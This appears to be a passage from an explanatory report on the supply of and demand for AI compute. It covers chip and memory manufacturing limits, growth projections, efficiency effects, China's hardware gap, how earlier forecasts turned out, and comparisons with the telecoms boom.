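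### From wafer to server

An accelerator begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Over several months, a factory called a fab prints layers of circuits on the wafer and then cuts it into rectangles called dies. The logic die, which does the calculations, can be at most about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of that size, and Nvidia's Blackwell uses two, so each wafer makes at most about 30 Blackwells.

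Defects reduce that number. The share of perfect dies falls exponentially with their size:

Y = e^(−AD)

where Y is the share without a defect, A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. At an illustrative 0.1 defects, 43 per cent of the largest dies would be perfect, compared with 67 per cent of dies a little under half that size. Manufacturers save many of the others by switching off the faulty parts.

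The logic die is idle much of the time because it has no data to process. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this idle time by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks beside the logic. A Blackwell has eight stacks, which sit with the logic dies on an interposer, usually a sheet of silicon with thousands of fine wires. Joining these parts is called advanced packaging. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the area of the largest single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so it would need more packaging capacity even if it made the same number of accelerators. Server makers then install the finished packages, 72 to a rack in Nvidia's standard system, with processors, networking and cooling.

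The scarcest input determines how many accelerators companies can make. If suppliers had enough logic dies for 8 million accelerators, packaging for 7 million and memory for 6 million, they could complete only 6 million, and a new logic fab would not increase that number.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025. Because newer chips are much faster, the 2026 sales amount to 23 million H100-equivalents. They would need 10 to 19 GW of IT power, based on Epoch AI's figures for Blackwell and for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin. That is close to the 10 to 15 GW that Anthropic's Amodei thought the whole industry was building this year, although the industry also needs power for Google's and Amazon's own chips.

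### What the chip makers say about shortages

TSMC expects its revenue to grow by 44 per cent in 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). Demand is growing at least as fast. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

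TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity this year, about 50 per cent more than in 2025. According to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), 70 to 80 per cent of that is for advanced manufacturing processes and 10 to 20 per cent is for packaging, testing and related work. Wei said that developing a new process, building the fabs and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Adding a fab for an existing process is much quicker. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which it expects to start production in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC can therefore still increase its 2030 output by ordering fabs in 2027 or 2028, provided it can get the equipment. In July it foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion, but in October it described equipment supply as tight.

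Memory makers are expanding more slowly. SK Hynix said in June that it planned to double its wafer capacity over five years and that shortages could continue well into the next decade, according to TechRadar. Doubling in five years is growth of only 15 per cent a year. HBM output can grow faster because newer memory holds more data per wafer and manufacturers can divert wafers from phones and PCs. That diversion leaves less memory for those devices, and TSMC reported in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of cheaper consumer devices.

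Nvidia's chip shortage may be smaller than the most often quoted figure suggests. 鲍 and 张 reported in September that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had recently said supply could meet only about 70 per cent of demand, but they did not say on what occasion. Fortune reported that in August Kress told investors that customers' forecasts implied a doubling of Nvidia's growth in the next fiscal year, while Nvidia forecast 70 per cent growth, and that Huang blamed supply for the difference. If Kress meant that customers wanted twice as many dollars' worth of chips, Nvidia could supply 170 for every 200 they wanted, or 85 per cent. The 70 per cent supply figure may be a garbled version of the growth forecast.

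Huang was also fairly positive about supply at a briefing in Taipei in June, where he said Nvidia had secured enormous volumes but supply was still constrained (Herald Business, 2026). In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75 per cent, either because it had found more supply or because it had become less cautious about what its suppliers could deliver.

Some shortages are outside the chip factories. Broadcom plans to install 1.3 GW of OpenAI's first custom accelerator in its 2027 fiscal year, but 鲍 and 张 report that the company expects land, power and finished buildings to determine when the chips can start working.

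### Why expansion is a test of demand

A shortage makes customers' forecasts less reliable, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need or to place the same order with two suppliers. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, built up stock when parts were scarce during the internet boom of the late 1990s. It wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after orders disappeared. Chip makers risk idle fabs if they build for inflated orders, so their willingness to build is some evidence that demand is real.

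In January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he was nervous about whether AI demand was real, because careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for the company. To check demand, TSMC now questions both its customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. By October it had also sent its own staff to check construction and power supplies at American data centres, and Wei said the findings were good. TSMC has better access than any satellite company and, unlike Nvidia, has not made large investments in the AI developers whose demand it is judging.

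How much TSMC's expansion proves depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose a fab earns profit G if the demand arrives and loses L if it does not. Building is worthwhile if the probability of demand is greater than

L / (G + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that a new fab would gain TSMC $30 billion if customers need it and lose $15 billion if they don't. TSMC should then build if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that they will. At a gross margin of 66 per cent, TSMC can justify a lot of expansion without believing its customers' most ambitious forecasts. If the expected demand doesn't arrive, it can convert some equipment to another process, and other customers might want the capacity. Wei said the schedule for TSMC's $265 billion Arizona programme would depend on the market, so the total is a target that TSMC can spread over many years.

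Memory makers may be reluctant to add capacity because they doubt that demand will last. They have reason to be careful, since SK Hynix made an operating loss of about $6 billion in 2023 after a glut. But they may also be holding back because, with only three large producers, each profits from high prices while the shortage continues. Altman's complaint about them might therefore be fair even if they believe his forecasts.

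TSMC's growth forecast is more informative than its willingness to build. In January it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow at a mid-to-high 50s percentage rate each year from 2024 to 2029, or about nine- to tenfold in total. That forecast is probably low, because TSMC has since raised its expected growth in total revenue for 2026 from about 30 to 44 per cent. Wallstreetcn reports that analysts expect TSMC to invest $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027, which is 21 to 45 per cent more than the midpoint of this year's range.

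### How researchers project compute

Independent researchers use two main methods. They extend the growth of recent years, or they estimate how much each input will allow and take the tightest limit. Epoch AI used the second method in its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which asked how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the study examined four constraints:

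| Constraint | What might be available by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | no fixed quantity | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

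Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chip supply, which was limited mainly by packaging and HBM. Latency, the delay while chips calculate and exchange results, also limits training speed. Many training steps must happen in order, so beyond some point extra chips cannot finish a run any sooner.

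The study estimated what would be possible and did not predict that anyone would pay for it. Its ranges are also extremely wide. The most optimistic chip estimate allows a training run 50 times as large as the most pessimistic one, mainly because the estimates rely on guesses about how fast factories would expand and what share of the chips one company would get.

Epoch AI has since measured faster growth than it assumed in 2024. It estimated that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the world's total AI compute about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two rates cannot both continue indefinitely, because the largest training runs would take a growing share of all chips. After four years, that share would be 5.3 times what it is now, unless companies trained for longer. Some models depart from the trend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used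 less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says the largest training runs may need 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The same range appeared in a 2025 study by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, so the report does not independently support Epoch AI's projections. With Rubin chips, at Epoch AI's 2.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, a 100-day run at 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed would total about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for each gigawatt of IT power. A run on 4 to 16 GW would therefore reach 6 × 10²⁸ to 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which fits the 2024 estimate. The better chips of 2030 would raise these totals.

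No existing site could supply that much power, and few announced ones could. The largest existing site has about 1 GW of IT power. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every 10 months, it would reach 29 GW by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's Ohio campus is due to have only 8 GW when construction ends in 2032. Either growth will slow or someone will have to announce a far larger site soon. A developer could also split one training run between several sites, which requires very fast connections and training methods that tolerate delays.

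### The growth arithmetic

Total compute grows when companies power more data centres and when each watt does more work:

growth in compute = growth in powered capacity × growth in compute per watt

If power capacity doubles each year and compute per watt improves 1.4-fold, for example, total compute grows 2.8-fold a year. The 1.4 comes from the records for a single site, for which Epoch AI found that compute grew 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold. Rubin chips provide 2.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, about 1.8 times Blackwell's 1.2 million, which is also a 1.4-fold improvement a year if generations come about 21 months apart. Nvidia claims a much larger gain of 5.4 times for Rubin, probably because it measures particular tasks or less precise arithmetic.

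The table applies the same 1.4-fold improvement to several plans and forecasts:

| Basis | Power, growth per year | Compute, growth per year | Compute after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold | 61 times |
| Largest single site, measured since 2024 | 2.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 119 times |
| Amodei's estimate for the industry | 3.0-fold | 4.2-fold | 311 times |
| Microsoft's plan to double in two years | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 15 times |
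| IEA's electricity forecast, if AI takes all the growth | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 10 times |

Microsoft has announced only two years of growth, and Amodei's estimate went only to 2029, so the last column extrapolates both beyond those periods. The IEA row starts from the 34 GW of AI IT power that Epoch AI's coverage implies for the world today. The IEA's forecast adds about 50 GW of average demand between 2026 and 2030, which could support roughly 55 GW of IT power. Given Epoch AI's uncertainty about the starting point, the resulting multiple could range from 8 to 14.

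The illustrative growth rate of 2.8-fold a year is below the measured rate but still very demanding. Four years of doubling power capacity would take AI data centres from 34 GW to about 540 GW of IT power, more than the average electricity consumption of the United States. TSMC's January forecast suggests slower growth. If each dollar of its accelerator revenue also brought 1.4 times as much compute each year, annual output would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Growth of around twofold a year would still give the world about 16 times today's compute by the end of 2030. The IEA and TSMC would both have to be badly wrong for the recent 3.3-fold rate to last until then.

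### Does efficiency reduce the need for chips?

Better software can reduce the compute a task needs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, a developer training a model to the same standard would need 65 per cent less compute each year. Inference has also become more efficient. Google reported that the energy used for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

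AI use has grown enormously, and without that growth the world would now need far fewer accelerators. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in spring 2025, about 50 times as many as a year before. The two token counts cover different products, and an answer that uses more tokens isn't necessarily more useful, but the counts still suggest that growth in use cancelled out the efficiency savings. Google's data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

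Economists call this kind of response the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Whether it happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the cost of a task falls by a factor *k* and use grows by *k* to the power *ε*, total compute changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1)

Suppose the compute cost of each task falls tenfold. If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.5, people do about 32 times as many tasks and total compute roughly triples. If ε is 0.5, they do about three times as many tasks and total compute falls to about a third of its previous level.

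Investors feared the second outcome in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained cheaply. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Its quarterly data-centre revenue has since risen from about $36 billion to $107.6 billion. Demand has outgrown the savings so far, although cheap models may not be the reason, since companies were also competing to build better ones. Wei told investors in October that efficient open models would increase demand for advanced chips by making AI cheaper to adopt, though a chip maker has an interest in predicting this.

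Evidence from a period of shortage may also not apply once supply is plentiful. When customers are waiting, a company can sell whatever computing time it saves, as Microsoft did. Once customers have enough, the company might use further savings to cancel chip orders instead. Efficiency gains, which had helped to drive the boom, could then worsen a downturn in chip sales.

### Must growth slow when spending does?

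The argument for a slowdown is mostly that spending cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. Recent growth in compute has come largely from spending that has doubled or nearly doubled in a year. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Four more annual doublings would take it to 22 per cent, considerably more than American businesses now invest in total.

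Growth in compute would begin to slow well before spending fell. In an illustrative case, the world's AI compute is 100 units at the end of 2026, with 70 of them installed that year, as 3.3-fold annual growth implies. Spending then grows by 60 per cent in 2027, as TrendForce expects for the largest companies, by 7 per cent in 2028, as Morgan Stanley expects, and not at all after that. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, and nobody retires old chips.

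| Year | Compute added | Total at year-end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 100 | 3.3-fold |
| 2027 | 157 | 257 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 235 | 492 | 1.9-fold |
| 2029 | 329 | 821 | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | 460 | 1,281 | 1.6-fold |

Total compute still grows 13-fold in four years, compared with 119-fold had the recent trend continued. If spending stayed flat, compute would eventually grow by a factor of 1.4 each year.

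A second reason, which Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave in 2025, is that larger expansions take longer to prepare. A company that once needed only to rent chips must now arrange power plants and new fabs. It therefore has to forecast demand further ahead, with less certainty, and investors will want more evidence before they commit.

One reply is that lenders could still lend much more. Epoch AI concluded in its August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That is persuasive for the next year or two, but companies can borrow to spend ahead of revenue only while lenders expect the revenue to come. Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth in a year is a stronger argument, because a company growing that fast can spend more without borrowing more relative to its income. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, the GDP limit would rise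 too.

Lower chip prices could also let the same budget buy more compute. Nvidia had a gross margin of about 75 per cent in its latest quarter, so an accelerator that sells for $40,000 costs it roughly $10,000 to make. If competition from Google, Amazon and others cut the margin to 50 per cent, the price would fall to $20,000 and buyers could afford twice as many. This could happen only once, and only if factories could make the extra chips. While TSMC and the memory makers are short of capacity, more spending mostly raises prices. An end to the shortage could therefore lower the cost of compute at about the time when spending growth slows, so compute growth would slow less than the table suggests.

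### China's chip limits

In China, the supply of chips limits growth more than electricity does. American export controls prevent TSMC and the main memory makers from selling their most advanced chips to Chinese accelerator designers, and keep the best chip-making machines out of the country. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has a data-centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where power is plentiful. The campus is one of the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026) found that it has about 7 per cent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

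Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. Coloured blurs on the cooling fans in satellite images were one sign that buildings had opened. Spinning fans blur this way because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI reduced the chip count to allow for empty racks, since racks in the district are reportedly about 76 per cent full. The campus's estimated cost of $6.4 billion works out to $79,000 per H100-equivalent, about two and a half times the figure for Microsoft's Georgia site.

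Horinger is also projected to become less efficient, instead of showing the usual improvement. It now has about 480,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW in early 2028, or about 400,000 per gigawatt, so power would double while compute grew by 74 per cent. The decline is probably because many of Huawei's older chips contained logic dies made by TSMC, while the newer ones depend on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment. One report says the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but only one new building was under construction in August.

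Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, half of them with slower memory because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 would use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM. Chinese factories would supply HBM for only about 240,000. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year. Huawei's total output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

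Chinese memory production should grow quickly, but Nvidia is improving too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, down from 73 times now. By then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would limit Huawei to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's compute output using domestic memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got domestically, it would reach only about 11 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly estimates that Huawei will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's compute in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Both estimates use Huawei's published plans, so they are not fully independent. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of logic, but its first accelerator built that way is due in 2030.

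Chinese AI developers have access to more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because they also rent foreign chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that this rented capacity will rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It already exceeds what Huawei will produce this year, but the US government could try to restrict these rentals.

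Developers with fewer chips can also make better use of them. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag of Chinese models at no more than nine months, despite the gap in hardware. Chinese developers have kept up partly by training on the outputs of American models, known as distillation, which American companies are trying to stop. A lack of chips may hurt them more in inference, because even a company that can train a good model needs many accelerators to serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

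## How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts about AI compute are for 2027 or later, so nobody can check them yet. Most of the spending forecasts that have come due were too low. Electricity use has grown more slowly than some experts predicted, and some data centres have opened late.

### Forecasts that have come due

Goldman Sachs calculated in December 2025 that Wall Street analysts had underestimated hyperscalers' capital spending two years in a row. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average estimate implied growth of about 20 per cent. Spending grew by more than 50 per cent each year, so it was at least 25 per cent higher than forecast (1.5 / 1.2).

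| Forecast | Made | By | Result | Result compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex grows about 20% in 2024 | January 2024 | Wall Street average | over 50% | spending at least 25% higher |
| Hyperscaler capex grows about 20% in 2025 | January 2025 | Wall Street average | over 50% | spending at least 25% higher |
| Five hyperscalers spend $527 billion in 2026 | December 2025 | Wall Street average | $720–740 billion for four of them, by their October guidance | at least 37% higher |
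| Meta spends $60–65 billion in 2025 | January 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | $72 billion | 11–20% higher |
| Microsoft spends about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025 | January 2025 | Brad Smith, Microsoft's president | $88 billion of capex of all kinds | at most 10% higher |
| The last six buildings at Abilene have power by mid-2026 | March 2025 | Crusoe, the developer | the last two opened around November 2026 | about four months late |
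| The world's data centres use about 640 TWh in 2026 | January 2024 | IEA | about 570 TWh, if use grows as fast as in 2025 | 11% lower |

The five companies in the third row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. During the autumn of 2025, analysts raised their estimate of these companies' spending from $465 billion to $527 billion. Within weeks, the first four alone were planning to spend over $640 billion. These errors compound from year to year. According to Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If their spending had then grown by 20 per cent a year, it would be $360 billion in 2026, about half of what they now expect to spend.

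Executives' forecasts were closer than analysts' because executives set the budgets they were predicting. The first forecasts from both executives in the table were still too low. A company can raise its guidance during the year as it approves more projects, and shareholders who dislike heavy spending may accept it more easily if the increases are announced in stages. Some of the extra spending in 2026 also went on higher memory prices, so forecasts of the amount of compute may have been more accurate than forecasts of its cost.

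The IEA's central forecast was a little over 800 TWh, including about 160 TWh for cryptocurrency, which the table leaves out. The likely result falls within the agency's wide range, but the central forecast was too high, while analysts' spending forecasts for the same period were far too low. Money spent on a data centre can take two years or more to raise electricity use, and some of it buys more efficient chips.

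These past errors are weak grounds for correcting the latest forecasts by the same margin. Adding 25 per cent to the $1.04 trillion that analysts expect the four companies to spend in 2027 would give $1.3 trillion, but the three years of capex in the table all belong to one boom, so they are closer to one test of the analysts than to three. The executives' targets are a selective sample, since only targets with a number and a date can be scored, and many of the boldest have no date or are not yet due.

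### Electricity forecasts that keep rising

Several organisations have sharply raised their long-range electricity forecasts before the old ones could be checked. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecast in April 2025 that American data centres would need about 78 GW in 2035. It raised the figure to 106 GW that December and to 194 GW in July 2026 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of the country's electricity by 2030, a range about 60 per cent higher than the institute had expected two years earlier (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

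A forecaster who uses the available information well should revise down about as often as up, because any predictable rise should already be in the forecast. BloombergNEF's two large increases in 15 months therefore suggest that it was reacting too slowly, although two revisions are few to judge by. The IEA, by contrast, has raised its projection for 2030 by only 6 per cent since 2025.

Measured electricity use does not yet support the higher forecasts. American data centres' use grew by only about 7 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, though the figures for the two years come from different studies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless forecasts 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 per cent of the country's electricity, which would require growth of about 26 per cent a year. This higher forecast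 reflects companies' planned equipment purchases.

Utilities are already spending money based on such forecasts. Their five-year spending plans grew by 20 per cent in a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

### What a panel of experts expected

Independent forecasts are a useful check on the industry's own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to collect forecasts precise enough to score later. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies.

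In August and September 2025 the institute asked its panel what share of American electricity would go to training and running AI systems, and told them the share was then about 1 per cent. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part, along with 58 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public. Respondents gave a median, which is a figure they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below, and a range they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the truth.

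| | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 3–6% | 5–10% | 8–20% |
| Typical expert's own 50 per cent range | 2–7% | 4.5–12% | 6–20% |
| Median superforecaster | 3% | 6% | 10% |

The public's answers were close to the experts'. A rise from 1 to 7 per cent in five years means growth of nearly 50 per cent a year, so even this cautious-looking forecast assumes a very large buildout. Experts with high forecasts pointed to projects such as Stargate, and many expected efficiency gains to lead to more use. Those with low forecasts expected efficiency to save power, citing DeepSeek, or doubted that AI companies could afford so much construction. Some noted that electric cars would raise the country's total electricity use, which would hold down AI's share.

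Many survey respondents started from published projections, so the survey is less independent of the energy forecasters than it looks. One respondent cited a Bloomberg forecast that data centres would use 8.6 per cent of American electricity in 2035. BloombergNEF now expects 20 per cent. The survey's median of 7 per cent may already be out of date because published projections have risen. If ordinary computing in 2030 uses no more electricity than all data centres did in 2025, Lawrence Berkeley's new estimate leaves about 450 TWh for AI, or 8 per cent of American electricity.

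By June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had not updated the electricity question from the panel's second survey. The first question it repeated came from the first survey, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made in late 2025 for the world's hyperscale data centres, defined as those with at least 100 MW. The median expert expected their capacity to grow from 36 GW in 2024 to 92 GW at the end of 2030, while superforecasters expected 86 GW. The experts' figure implies that companies will add about 9 GW a year, less than the 10 to 15 GW that Amodei thought the industry was building in 2026. If he is right and most of that is in large sites, the experts' forecast is too low.

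The same panel has underestimated AI's abilities by much more. In that survey, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 33 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. This is only weak evidence that the panel's electricity forecasts are low as well, because a developer can improve a test score with new software, while a new data centre needs transformers, turbines and permits.

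### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd made a broader check, comparing predictions from 2025 with what had happened since (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He examined his own predictions, some from an article and some submitted to the LEAP panel, alongside those of AI experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders. For each question he assessed whether people had expected too much or too little. For his own formal forecasts, he also checked whether the result fell within the range he had given.

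Todd concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. The main exception was company leaders, who had been slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, events they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

Some of the largest errors were in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had told governments that experts expected a score of 75 per cent by 2030.

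These examples provide little direct evidence about compute forecasts. Todd's scored questions concern test results, the use of AI at work and revenue, and the company leaders he credits mostly predicted what AI would be able to do. A leader can predict AI's abilities almost correctly but misjudge how many gigawatts they will require, since better methods may achieve the same abilities with fewer chips.

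Revenue forecasts are the most closely linked to compute, because developers set their compute budgets largely by the sales they expect. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, had the largest developer earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion for that month. Revenue is the one subject on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic, while he was too cautious about almost everything else. He predicted $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026, which would mean more than doubling the July figure in five months. A buyer who ordered chips on the basis of that forecast could now be in financial trouble.

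### Two false alarms in early 2025

Twice in early 2025, investors thought demand for compute was beginning to fall. The first scare followed DeepSeek's release on 20 January of R1, a model that reasons step by step. DeepSeek had estimated that training R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, far less than American developers were spending. That figure covered chip time for the final training run but excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

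Many investors inferred that if a strong model needed so few chips, the planned data centres were largely unnecessary. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares plunged, and those of the power companies Vistra and Constellation fell by more than 20 per cent. But none of the four largest hyperscalers cut its spending plans for the year. Google, for example, announced a week later that it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, and it ultimately spent $91 billion.

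Developers were competing to build the best model, so they could adopt DeepSeek's methods and still use all their own chips. The investors had assumed that developers wanted to reach a fixed standard as cheaply as possible. DeepSeek itself wanted more hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips and had never been money.

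The second alarm began with better evidence. On 21 February analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases on American data centres totalling a couple of hundred megawatts. They thought it might have more capacity than it needed. In March they said it had also dropped about 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. Microsoft replied that it might slow down or adjust in some areas but would still spend the planned $80 billion that fiscal year.

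TD Cowen seems to have been right about Microsoft's leases, but many readers of its notes mistakenly took one company's retreat as a sign of weak demand everywhere. The analysts reported in March that Google and Meta had taken over some of the abandoned capacity, and they attributed much of the pullback to Microsoft's decision to support less of OpenAI's training. Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI in January, and OpenAI was taking its demand to other suppliers, including Oracle.

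Microsoft was soon short of capacity, and by the autumn it was signing contracts to rent GPUs from neoclouds such as Nebius and IREN. It might have needed fewer of these contracts if it had kept the data-centre leases it abandoned, though some of those sites may have been in the wrong places or due to open too late.

Neither episode shows that the next warning will be false. People who ignored every warning would also have done well until a boom ended, and the AI boom has not yet ended, although an earlier boom has.

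### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s American network companies spent heavily on optical fibre, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came largely from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the biggest internet networks, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report. If traffic doubles every *d* days, it grows each year by a factor of

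2^(365/d)

A popular claim held that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year. Traffic had grown roughly that fast for a short time around 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, found that it had since slowed to about a doubling each year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate, compared with about 16-fold at the measured rate.

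The claim made almost any network look too small, though few companies built for the full 25,000-fold increase. Several carriers dug routes between the same cities, each expecting to win a large share of the traffic. Extra fibre cost little once a trench was open, so they laid far more than they initially needed. Engineers then learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Prices collapsed, and carriers that had borrowed to build could not repay their debts. Less than a tenth of the fibre was in use when Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, WorldCom after a huge accounting fraud.

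During the boom, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* in 1999 that it was reasonable to expect half of the American grid to be powering the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. In 2010 data centres used about 2 per cent of the country's electricity. Huber and Mills also counted office computers and other equipment, but the total would be far below half under any sensible definition.

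The AI buildout resembles the telecom boom in several ways. Many of the growth figures come from companies that sell compute, just as WorldCom supplied figures for internet traffic. Developers compete for the same customers, and if each builds for the share it hopes to win, together they will build too much. Each new generation of chips does more work per watt, much as extra colours of light let each fibre carry more data. Suppliers are again lending to their customers, and borrowing is rising.

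The most important difference is that customers are already using the chips. Most of the fibre sat unused from the day it was laid, whereas Microsoft sells spare computing capacity within the quarter and Anthropic has paid far above normal prices for more. AI companies also find it harder to overbuild, because shortages of advanced chips, memory and grid connections limit how far construction can run ahead of demand, while fibre was cheap and plentiful. Unlike most of the new carriers, the largest builders have profitable businesses that could absorb a loss, although their spare cash is shrinking.

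Chips also age much faster than fibre. Suppose companies built for compute to grow 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate, but demand only doubled each year. After four years they would have about seven times the capacity they needed. Demand would take nearly three more years to catch up, about half the six years Google expects a server to last. Fibre laid in the 1990s stayed useful for decades and later carried cheap video and cloud services. A surplus of AI chips would leave less of lasting use, apart from the buildings and their power connections.

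Strong demand today only partly protects companies that are building for AI. Internet traffic kept growing at close to its measured rate through the telecom crash, but carriers still failed because they had borrowed on the expectation of much faster growth. Similarly, AI use could double every year and companies that had planned for it to triple could still go bankrupt.

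## How governments and voters have responded

Officials have to decide on permits, power lines and electricity prices before anyone knows whether the industry's forecasts are right. They have cited the same expected growth as a reason to speed up data-centre construction, to charge data centres more and to block them. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local votes.

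### What officials do with the forecasts

American federal policy has mostly favoured faster construction. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them. A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand or if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.

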